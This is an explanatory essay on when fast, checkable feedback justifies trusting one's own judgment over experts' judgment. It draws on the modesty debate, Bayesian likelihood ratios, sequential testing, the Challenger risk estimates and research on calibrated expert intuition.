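# Fast, checkable feedback as a condition for trusting one's own judgment against experts

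## What the principle says and where it comes from

Almost everyone follows expert advice on some questions and overrules it on others. One common principle for deciding which to do is that a person may reasonably back their own judgment against expert opinion when a quick, easy test will show who was right. When no such test exists, they should give the experts' view far more weight.

A home cook who suspects that a cookbook's baking time is too long for her oven can bake a tray of biscuits by the book and see whether they burn, risking only some flour and butter. If she decides that cardiologists are wrong about salt, nothing that happens in her kitchen this year will show whether she was right. Most people would let her overrule the cookbook but urge her to listen to the cardiologists, though she has trained in neither baking nor medicine.

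The advice conflates two claims. Where tests are quick, people who disagree with experts are more likely to be right, and they also lose less by disagreeing, whether or not they are right. A cook may well be wrong about the baking time but loses very little by finding out.

### The argument over modesty

The principle is part of a dispute about modest epistemology, the view that people should base their beliefs on the balance of expert and peer opinion and give their own reasoning little extra weight. Deference means adopting the experts' view because it is theirs. A dissenter is anyone who disagrees with the prevailing expert opinion, including an expert in the field.

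Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who later researched catastrophic biological risks, defended one of the most uncompromising forms of modesty. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that in virtually all cases a person's credence, or degree of belief stated as a probability, should be "dominated by the balance of credences held by your epistemic peers and superiors". A peer is someone equally likely to judge the matter correctly, and a superior is someone more likely to. On this view, a person's own conviction should get the same weight as a single peer's.

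In Lewis's central example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons, yet Adam's credence that a particular tree is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows only those two numbers, and that the pair are equally reliable, has no reason to favour either and should say 0.6. Over ten thousand such trees, the outsider would make smaller errors this way than by always leaning towards Adam or always towards Beatrice. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so he should say 0.6 too. If he then raises the figure because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, since his 0.8 already included them. If he disagreed with a real expert, he should move even further towards the expert's figure. Lewis compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, and someone who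 can read the clock would not average the two.

Lewis concedes that splitting the difference is only an approximation, and illustrates this with a puzzle from the software developer Hal Finney. Two coins have both landed heads, and two people each see a different one. Each reports a probability of one half that both coins are heads. On hearing each other's reports, both should become certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Averaging the reports would leave them at one half, because an average can lose the evidence behind the numbers.

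Academic philosophers defend related but milder views. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, starts from the idea that rational confidence should reflect evidence of one's own fallibility. Someone who finishes a calculation and then learns that the room was short of oxygen should trust the answer less, however clear-headed they feel. The best-known objection to this modesty is that it undermines itself, because it is a contested philosophical claim and a modest person should therefore not be very sure of it. Lewis exempts modesty from its own requirements and admits that this is inelegant. Christensen argues instead that a person can rationally keep believing modestly while doubting that it is rational to do so. The principle about quick tests faces a similar problem, since no quick test will settle whether it is correct.

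The most prominent reply to modesty came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argued that how far to trust an institution depends on what its members gain by being right. He deferred entirely to the stock market on short-term prices, because traders earn fortunes by spotting errors and quickly learn whether they have succeeded. He did not defer to the Bank of Japan, because its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew and no outsider could profit by correcting their mistakes. So he felt free to side with economists who argued on their blogs that the bank was creating too little money. The same reasoning led him to spend about $600 on bright lights for his wife's winter depression without first asking why doctors did not recommend it.

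Yudkowsky's general answer is to decide case by case whom to trust, "checking the results whenever you can, and building up skill". But he expects a person to improve substantially on civilisation's knowledge only perhaps twice in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, they might combine other people's dissenting work into something better for their own use. Far more often, they will only be choosing a side in an existing dispute between experts.

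Lewis and Yudkowsky agree that experts sometimes fail badly and that most people who think they have caught such a failure are mistaken. They disagree about whether anyone can tell beforehand which challenges to the experts are right. Lewis looked at people with a reputation as good contrarians and judged that their bold guesses beat chance but were still wrong more often than right. He also points out that nearly every crank has a story about why the mainstream is biased, so having such a story proves little. Yudkowsky replies that a person who is awake can tell that he is awake, even though a dreamer cannot tell that he is dreaming. Likewise, the fact that some people misuse a way of reasoning is no proof that nobody can use it well. This reply works only if the person who is awake has some sign that the dreamer lacks.

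Both supporters and opponents of modesty accept a record of checked results as a reason to trust someone's judgment. In *Trusting experts*, a public debate between Lewis and Habryka (2018), Lewis said that expertise, for the purpose of deference, just means predictive accuracy. He concluded that a modest person should follow a superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, over intelligence analysts with higher standing but a worse record. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a firm opponent of modesty, lists a "track record of testable predictions" among the means of judging who deserves to count as a peer. In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, he accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, but rejects the stronger demand that people have some private information to point to before weighing their own view above others'. One reader came close to the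 principle itself by replying that immodesty is easiest to justify on simple mathematical or observational problems, and hardest where the observations are known to few or depend heavily on interpretation.

### Credence, odds and a burnt tray

To see how a test changes a belief, suppose the cook starts with a credence of 0.2 that the stated baking time is too long for her oven. Her odds are the probability that this is true divided by the probability that it is false, which is 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

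She bakes by the book and the biscuits burn. If the time really is too long, that would happen nine times in ten. If the time is fine, she might still burn a batch 15% of the time, through a misread dial or a long telephone call. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if one view is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival view is true. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.15, which is 6. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, says to multiply the old odds by this ratio:

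new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1/4) × 6 = 6/4

Odds of 6 to 4 equal a credence of 0.6. After one burnt tray, she has gone from thinking the cookbook is probably right to thinking it is probably wrong, but she is still far from sure. A second burnt tray would raise the odds to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9, provided the accidents that might explain the two trays are independent. If she misread the dial once and then left it where it was, the second tray adds almost no evidence.

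The tray gave her feedback, which is information from the world, received after making a judgment, about whether it was right. It also gave her some warrant, which is good reason to think a belief is true. Warrant is different from good reason to act on a belief. She already had an excellent reason to try the experiment when her credence was only 0.2.

Expert reactions are not feedback in this sense, and much of the disagreement between Lewis and Yudkowsky comes from that difference. Lewis holds that the natural test of a supposedly powerful new argument is to show it to experts and see whether they change their minds. If they barely do, the person who made the argument should conclude that it was weaker than it seemed. The great advantage of this test is that people can use it on questions that will not be settled for decades. But it assumes that experts respond to good arguments, which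 dissenters often dispute. So Lewis suggests keeping two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". The dissenter can keep developing and publishing the first while relying on the second.

### What makes a test worth having

"Quick and cheap" names two properties of a good test. At least two others matter as much.

The speed of feedback is how soon a person finds out whether a belief was right. It determines how many chances they have to correct the belief, and whether any come before it has had its effects.

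The cost of a test includes both the price of running it and the loss if the dissenter turns out to be wrong, and people easily confuse the two. Lewis opens his essay with a mother who plans to "short" Google's stock, or bet that its price will fall. Placing the trade costs little, and she may find out within days whether she was right. But if she is wrong, she could lose more than she put in, and perhaps be ruined, because there is no limit to how high a share price can rise.

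The test also separates the rival views poorly, because the price might fall for reasons unconnected with her theory, and a win would be nearly as likely if she knew nothing. The likelihood ratio measures how sharply a test separates such views. A result that both views predict equally well has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Yudkowsky's own leading example has this weakness. Soon after he criticised the Bank of Japan, the bank reversed course, and *Inadequate Equilibria* cites the real growth of 2.3% that followed as a sign that the critics had been right. The result came quickly, but it was only moderate evidence for the critics, because many things move a national economy at once and one good spell after a change of policy would not be very surprising even if they had been wrong. One commenter on the book also noted that between 1992 and 2007 Japanese output per working-age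 adult had grown by 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States, which makes the old policy look less plainly disastrous.

The remaining property is independence from the person judging, which means that someone who does not share the dissenter's theory or hopes can read the result and reach the same verdict. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" when an average adult can recognise its successes, such as a broken-down car that now starts or an axe that hits its target. Some other fields can be checked indirectly. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. In still other fields, only people who already have good judgment can recognise a good result, and the results cannot be checked through a neighbouring field. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples. In these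 fields, a person with poor judgment will choose poor advisers, who then confirm the errors that led to the choice, and this can happen without laziness or bad faith.

Feedback on a factual question can also lack independence if the person who holds the theory judges the outcome. Lewis is content to believe someone who reports that a diet helped their back pain, since people have privileged access to what works for them. He is much more sceptical when they use this one unblinded trial to argue against doctors in general. The test may have been quick and nearly free, but it was not sharp or independent.

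### Three jobs for feedback

Feedback can correct a belief, train a judge, or limit the damage of a mistake. The principle has a different force in each case.

To correct a belief, a test must above all be sharp. But a test gives a belief no warrant until the result is in. Before she bakes, the cook's credence is 0.2 whether she will have the answer in an hour or in thirty years. An easy test can even count against a dissenter who has not yet run it. Economists joke about a colleague who refuses to believe there is a $20 bill on the pavement because someone would already have picked it up. Yudkowsky adds that the colleague would have a point if the bill had been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours. If thousands of capable people have a motive to run a quick test, they have probably run it, and a newcomer who expects it to overturn their view should wonder why it has not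 done so. This worry does not apply to the cook, because nobody else has tried the recipe in her oven.

Repeated feedback over many cases can improve a person's judgment until it deserves trust on a new case before the result is known, at least under the conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out, a predictable environment and enough practice in it. Fast feedback is therefore a reason to trust whoever has been receiving it. That is sometimes the dissenter, but it is often the experts, because they have usually had the practice and a dissenter from outside the field has not. Yudkowsky's deference to stock traders rests partly on this.

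Feedback can limit the damage from a mistake even when it is not good enough to justify trusting one's own judgment. Someone who tries an unusual diet and feels faint on the third day can stop without learning whether the theory behind the diet was true. The warning only has to come early enough, and the mistake has to be reversible. Feedback of this kind can justify a great deal of experimenting by people who are probably wrong, but it gives them no reason to trust their own judgment over the experts'. Someone who thinks a harmless remedy has a 10% chance of working may have good reason to try it, but should still expect it to fail.

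## How much one test tells, and how long a verdict takes

The burnt tray multiplied the cook's odds by 6, which changed her mind because she had started at 1 to 4. If she had started at 1 to 1,000, the belief would still have been very improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a blood test for HIV that comes back positive for 99% of people who have the virus and 5% of people who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 20. If one in ten people in a patient's risk group has the virus, a positive result raises the credence that the patient has it from 0.1 to 0.69. If only one in a thousand has it, the same result raises the credence from 0.001 to just 0.02, and the sensible response is a second, more rigorous test.

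A dissenter who takes the experts seriously starts out more like the second patient. One good result will rarely be enough, so the number of good results they need matters.

### Counting the trials

Suppose a man believes his knee predicts the weather. If it aches in the evening, he expects the next day to be wetter than usual for the season, and otherwise drier. He thinks he will be right 60% of the time. Meteorologists think the knee is no better than a coin flip, so they expect him to be right 50% of the time.

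Each correct forecast multiplies his odds by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If he starts at odds of 1 to 20 and wants to reach 20 to 1, his results must multiply the odds by 400.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If he is right about his knee, the average amount that one forecast adds to the logarithm of his odds is:

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

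Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each possible result, weight it by how probable that result is if the dissenter is right, and add up the answers. It is never negative, and it adds up across independent tests. The number of trials he needs is then roughly:

trials ≈ ln(required change in odds) / average gain per trial = ln 400 / 0.0201 ≈ 300

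The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* derives this division from a result by the statistician Abraham Wald. If the man were bolder and expected to be right 90% of the time, and was, each forecast would add 0.37 on average and he would need far fewer forecasts, about 16.

| Dissenter's prediction, against 50% | Average gain per trial | Trials needed | At one a day | At one a year |
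|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 30,000 | 82 years | 30,000 years |
| 60% | 0.020 | 300 | 10 months | 300 years |
| 90% | 0.37 | 16 | 16 days | 16 years |

These figures are averages, and bad luck can make the actual numbers much higher. Even if the knee really is right 60% of the time, there is nearly a one in five chance that after 300 forecasts the man's odds will still be below even.

The number of trials needed depends much less on the experts' initial scepticism than on the size of the claimed effect. If they had put his odds at 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 20, he would still need only about 490 trials to reach 20 to 1. But for predictions close to 50%, halving the claimed advantage roughly quadruples the number of trials.

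Bolder false claims can also be refuted with fewer forecasts. If the man claims 90% and the meteorologists are right, about 12 forecasts will, on average, cut the odds that he is right by a factor of 400.

Better analysis of the same forecasts would not shorten the wait much. Wald's procedure sets an upper and a lower limit for the likelihood ratio in advance, recalculates the ratio after every trial, and stops as soon as the ratio reaches either limit. It often needs half as many observations as a test that fixes the number beforehand. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other procedure with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. To get an answer sooner, the man would have to make a sharper prediction or collect independent results faster.

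### Information per year

The useful measure of feedback speed is the average gain per trial multiplied by the number of independent trials in a year. In the table, a daily test of a 51% claim takes 82 years and a yearly test of a 90% claim takes 16, so someone who gets daily results can learn more slowly than someone who gets one a year. Many investors learn this slowly despite frequent results, because investment returns are noisy.

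That number can rise without a longer wait. If 300 people with the same kind of knee each made one forecast, they could have their answer the next day, provided they lived in places with unrelated weather. If they all lived in one town, a single shower would decide all 300 forecasts, just as one misread dial could burn both of the cook's trays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating results that depend on one another as a single extended test.

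### When nothing happens

Many disputes are about how likely a rare disaster is, and in most years the only evidence is that it has not happened. Suppose a dissenter puts the risk at 1% a year, the experts put it at 0.1%, and thirty years pass without the disaster. The probability of that is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, if the dissenter is right, and 0.999³⁰, or 0.97, if the experts are. The likelihood ratio is 0.74 divided by 0.97, or about 0.76. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in the dissenter's figure should lower it to 0.43.

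Thirty years without a disaster therefore counts only slightly against the dissenter. It would take more than 650 years without one to cut the odds that the dissenter is right by a factor of 400. A single disaster would multiply those odds by 10. If the dissenter is right, moving the odds from 20 to 1 against to 20 to 1 in favor would take about 430 years on average, long enough for about four disasters.

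NASA's managers and engineers had a dispute of this kind about the space shuttle. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. The engineers' figure gave a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the 24 before the loss favoured the managers' figure by a ratio of only about 1.3. The one loss favoured the engineers' figure by a ratio of 1,000. Yet officials had repeatedly treated earlier safe flights as a reason to accept the same risk again, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian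 roulette.

There has been no war on the scale of the two world wars since 1945, and scholars disagree about whether the world has become more peaceful or has merely been lucky. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changes. The postwar pattern of one large war every 12.8 years on average would have to last another 100 years before 95% of these simulated histories contained more large wars than the real one.

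The political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked only at the very largest wars, which have come once or twice a century. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he estimated that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without one before anyone could be confident that the rate had fallen. Both men used conventional statistical confidence rather than odds of 20 to 1, but their answers are of the same order of magnitude as the calculation above.

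A rare event can be tested for quickly if it has many chances to happen at once. A physicist who thinks that protons very occasionally decay can use a detector to monitor trillions of them instead of waiting for a particular one to decay. A single confirmed decay would refute the theory that protons never decay.

More detail about each case can also help. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset suggested that data on where countries fought, who took part and why might shorten the wait somewhat. On some shuttle flights that came home safely, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, a detail that a count of successes would leave out. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk were high, near failures like these should appear within a reasonable number of flights, whereas if it were 1 in 100,000, almost every flight would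 be perfect. The erosion was a proxy, and such early signs can mislead when used in place of the final outcome.

### When more tests do not help

All these calculations assume that the two sides predict different things. Suppose a dissenter expects a new sea wall to collapse in the next big storm and its engineers expect it to hold. Both predict dry streets on an ordinary day, so even ten thousand ordinary days won't help show who is right. If two theories make the same predictions about everything, evidence against their rivals raises the probability of both by the same factor, and people can choose between them only by how plausible each seemed beforehand.

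The two sides must also agree on what a result means. NASA's officials noticed that the worst erosion was only a third as deep as the erosion at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and concluded that they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of something nobody understood. When people disagree this much about how probable a result is under each view, the same result can make them disagree even more.

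The French physicist Pierre Duhem thought that this difficulty was built into physics. To get a prediction out of a theory, a scientist needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, the fault may lie in any of these assumptions rather than in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his best-known example. In the nineteenth century, the particle theory of light predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that it had refuted only the combination of the particle theory and the assumptions behind its prediction, and that physicists could have kept the particle theory by changing those assumptions if they had cared enough to do so. The philosopher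 W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge.

An auxiliary assumption can limit how much failed forecasts count against a claim. Suppose the man with the knee claims 90% accuracy but allows a 30% chance that his new painkillers have dulled it, leaving him no better than a coin. His forecasts then turn out to be right half the time. However many he makes, the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.3, because these results are just as likely if the painkillers dulled his knee as if the meteorologists are right that it never worked. His odds will fall from 1 to 20 to about 1 to 67 and stay there. Repeating the test while he takes the painkillers won't help, but he could stop taking them for a month and try again.

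Excuses of this kind are sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and the search for an eighth led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity. In both cases astronomers could test the excuse by looking for the planet.

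Rival scientists can try to rule out excuses by agreeing on the test beforehand. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test agreed on by leading supporters of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Before collecting data, both camps and a neutral group published their predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. The neutral researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures of faces, objects and letters.

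Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchronisation between areas at the back. Neither appeared, though each theory also got some things right. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They had warned that supporters could revise their claims about which brain areas were involved while keeping the mathematical core of their theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* likewise describes the predictions as peripheral to both theories. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. The advance agreement made it hard to deny that predictions had failed, but it did not settle how much each failure should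 lower confidence in a theory.

A tester can also spoil a good test by stopping when he likes the results. Suppose the knee predicts no better than a coin flip, and its owner stops as soon as his hits outnumber his misses. He has a 75% chance of reaching that point within ten days, and he is certain to reach it eventually if he keeps going. Similarly, p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when researchers look at the data to decide when to stop, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains.

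The likelihood ratio holds up much better. When the man's hits first outnumber his misses, the ratio in favour of his 60% claim is at most 1.2, which is very weak evidence. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains the general result by treating a test as a bet. If the man starts with £1 and multiplies his money by 1.2 after each hit and 0.8 after each miss, his money always equals the likelihood ratio. If his knee predicts no better than chance, the game is fair, and he can't make it profitable on average by choosing when to quit. But if he reached £400 in more than 1 in 400 attempts, he could quit each time he got there and make a profit on average. So the chance that a false claim ever reaches a ratio of 400 is at most 1 in 400, however long the test runs. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that such guarantees hold whatever the reason for stopping, including an order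 from the boss.

But the man must fix both predictions in advance and count every trial. If he discards a disappointing run and starts again, the new run also has up to a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a ratio of 20 by luck. Over twenty runs, the chance that at least one gets there could be as high as 64%. Someone who hears only about that run can't tell it from real success.

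## How feedback makes judgment reliable, for experts and outsiders

The man with the aching knee used feedback to test one claim, but feedback can also train a person's judgment. Some nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell which babies were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers went through specific cases with them and found that the nurses were responding to a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

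Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), use the nurses as an example of intuition that works, and ask how to tell it from intuition that doesn't. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions misled them. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, usually after thinking of only one option. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

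### What practice can teach

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, held that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Chess masters may have stored 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, usually over a decade of serious play. After a brief look, they can recall a position from a real game better than a novice can. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

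If intuition is recognition, it depends on a predictable environment, in which observable cues reliably signal what will happen. People also need a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, as does a baby with an infection. But a share that is about to rise probably doesn't, because traders would already have acted on any sign.

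A predictable environment can still contain a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bets pay off often enough for players to learn to recognize them. Even long experience may not cover the case at hand. A commander who has fought hundreds of house fires may never have seen a fire in a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its heat shielding.

Larrick and Feiler say top-level skill usually takes about ten years or 10,000 hours of practice, though some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000 hours. The practice also has to be demanding. A doctor who sees only simple cases, or a tennis player who faces only beginners, soon stops improving.

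Confidence is not one of the conditions for reliable judgment. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and each time he was convinced he knew how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so a few weak pieces of evidence can produce strong conviction if they agree.

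When people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed experiments in which people estimated an unknown quantity by giving a range they thought had only a 2% chance of missing the true value. The true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time.

People with and without skill both feel certain, so certainty can't distinguish Yudkowsky's waking person from his dreamer. Kahneman and Klein would look instead at whether the environment is predictable and how much feedback the person has had in it. Other people can check both conditions as easily for a dissenter as for an expert.

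### Good at one task, poor at the next

Before Kahneman and Klein, psychologists had disagreed for years about whether experts had good judgment. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traced much of the disagreement to the fields they studied, because physicists had impressed the researchers who studied them and clinical psychologists had not.

He found evidence of real skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Most of the second group have to judge what people will do, often without learning whether they were right. By contrast, grain doesn't change during an inspection, so a second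 inspector can check the first one's judgment.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be reliable in assessing the money customers owe a company but much less so in detecting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

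A dissenter should ask whether the experts have had feedback on the particular task in dispute. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures arrives late and is hard to interpret. The confidence they earned on short-term judgments can carry over to long-term ones.

Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one field rarely transfers to another, so a dissenter, too, gains little authority on vaccines from having been right about the housing market. Clear feedback may also teach people where their skill ends. Klein noticed that weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence, and know who could answer them better.

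### Feedback that misleads

People can still learn the wrong lesson from quick, clear feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth describes an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. The patients he suspected fell ill as he had predicted, because he was infecting them.

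The doctor's forecasts would have impressed anyone who kept score. Each new case would have been evidence that he was spotting typhoid early rather than guessing. But he would have seen the same cases if he was spreading typhoid, so no number of them could have exposed the mistake. To discover it, he would have had to leave some of the suspected patients alone, or wash his hands.

Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked", and whole professions can work in them. Doctors bled their patients for centuries without realising that it did harm. Many patients recover whatever the treatment, and a doctor who bled all his patients would have seen those recoveries as successes.

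Incomplete feedback can also mislead. Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out in 1978 that managers learn how the people they hired turned out, but not how the people they rejected would have done. Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants and 15 of them do well. He will probably conclude that he is good at judging applicants. If 60 of the 80 people he rejected would also have done well, he could have done as well by choosing at random. If only 20 of them would have, he chose much better than chance. He sees the same results in both cases, so he could hire this way for another thirty years without learning which is true.

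When shopkeepers have stock left over, they know exactly how far they overestimated demand, but when they sell out, they don't know how much more they could have sold. Larrick and Feiler report that this gap in feedback leads people to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in the subject and rewarded for accuracy.

Dissenters create gaps like these whenever they act on their own view and never try the alternative. A driver who is sure the official diversion is slower, and always takes the back roads, learns every day how long the back roads take but never how long the diversion takes.

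### Forecasters, physicians and pundits

Psychologists often measure the quality of probability judgments by their calibration. A person is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American weather forecasters were reliably well calibrated. When the forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

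The US National Weather Service had routinely given the public probabilities of rain since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, and each forecaster found out within a day or so whether it had rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this daily practice might explain the forecasters' success, but warned that nobody had separated its effect from those of training, instructions or the kind of question. Forecasters also had historical records and weather models to consult.

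Physicians did worse with pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia in possible cases. More recently, doctors at a children's emergency department wrote down their estimates before ordering chest X-rays for 2,071 patients. Among the patients they gave more than a 75% chance of pneumonia, X-rays showed definite pneumonia in 31%, and definite or probable pneumonia in 53%. That group had only about three dozen patients, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* describes a survey of more than 550 clinicians that also found overestimates.

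Poor feedback is a plausible reason. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may prescribe antibiotics, and if the patient gets better, the diagnosis looks right even if it was wrong. The doctors may also have been cautious, since missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

Calibration is only part of good judgment, however. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of days and "10%" on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated. The difference between them is resolution, the ability to sort the wet days from the dry ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that separates the two qualities:

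average squared error = uncertainty of the event + miscalibration − resolution

The error on each day is the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both forecasters, and neither is miscalibrated. The first has a resolution of zero and an average squared error of 0.21. The second has a resolution of 0.12, which lowers the average squared error to 0.09.

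The doctors had poor calibration but useful resolution. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors were sensitive to which symptoms were better signs of pneumonia and seemed to properly account for how common the disease was. In the children's emergency department, definite pneumonia was seven times as common among patients to whom doctors gave more than a 75% chance as among those to whom they gave less than 5%. Overall, 7% of the patients had it. A parent who gave every child a 7% chance would have been better calibrated than the doctors, but would have had no idea which children were ill.

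So an outsider can be right that experts are overconfident and still be unable to replace them. The sensible response would be to lower these doctors' high estimates but keep their ranking of the patients.

Long-range political forecasters seem to have had little resolution to keep. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some fifteen years studying experts' forecasts of political and economic events. By the time he published the results in 2005, it was clear that on long-range questions these highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. (Larrick and Feiler are slightly kinder, and call political pundits marginally better than novices.)

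In Tetlock's study, experts and newspaper readers did equally badly. Kahneman and Klein blame an unpredictable environment. They suggest that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody could have known how. But experts who seldom get clear feedback would fail to learn even in a predictable world, so the equal scores alone can't establish whether predictability or feedback was missing. Superforecasters' success suggests that some political events are predictable at short range. Either way, Tetlock's results give little support for independent judgment, because the newspaper readers also did badly.

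### Where the experts are hardest to beat

These findings complicate the principle that people should trust their own judgment over experts' where tests are quick, because the conditions that let an outsider check a belief easily are much the same as those that make experts reliable. An amateur who has no information that the weather service lacks, and who insists the day will be dry when the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain, will be wrong nine times in ten. But a newspaper reader who disagrees with a political expert about the state of the world in twenty years may be as likely to be right as the expert.

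Experts in testable fields also learn from more than their own results. A medical student absorbs the lessons of thousands of studies before meeting patients. An outsider who relies on private trial and error is at a disadvantage against experts who draw on the field's pooled knowledge. If an environment offers a simple, reliable cue, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough practice and fast feedback to have found it, so an overlooked cue of that kind would be very surprising.

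Quick tests help only once someone runs them. Suppose 200 people each believe that they can forecast local rain better than the professionals, and two of them are right. Before any test, each should put the probability that they are better at only 1%. They then make daily forecasts and keep score to see whether the likelihood ratio in their favour ever reaches 400. Anyone who is wrong has at most a 1 in 400 chance of ever reaching it, so on average fewer than one of the 198 people who are wrong will do so. The two who are right should both reach it eventually. Someone who reaches 400 therefore has about a four in five chance of being right, and most of the others will have had good reason to give up.

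The 200 people with theories about what the world will be like in twenty years could all keep believing them for those two decades. After that, each would get only one result, which would barely distinguish skill from luck.

So dissenters in testable fields are more likely to be right if they have already passed the tests, and often less likely if they haven't. People may find the principle convincing because they mostly think of the dissenters who passed. Those who failed, such as amateurs who wrongly forecast the next day's rain, soon stopped talking about their predictions.

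Outsiders start with better odds when they have had feedback that the experts have not, as a cook has from using her own oven. Someone who has kept a rain gauge in the same valley for ten years has more than 3,600 daily results from a place the regional forecaster may never have visited. Klein's forecasters readily accept that people elsewhere understand their own local weather better, so they would not be surprised if that person's forecasts for the valley beat theirs.

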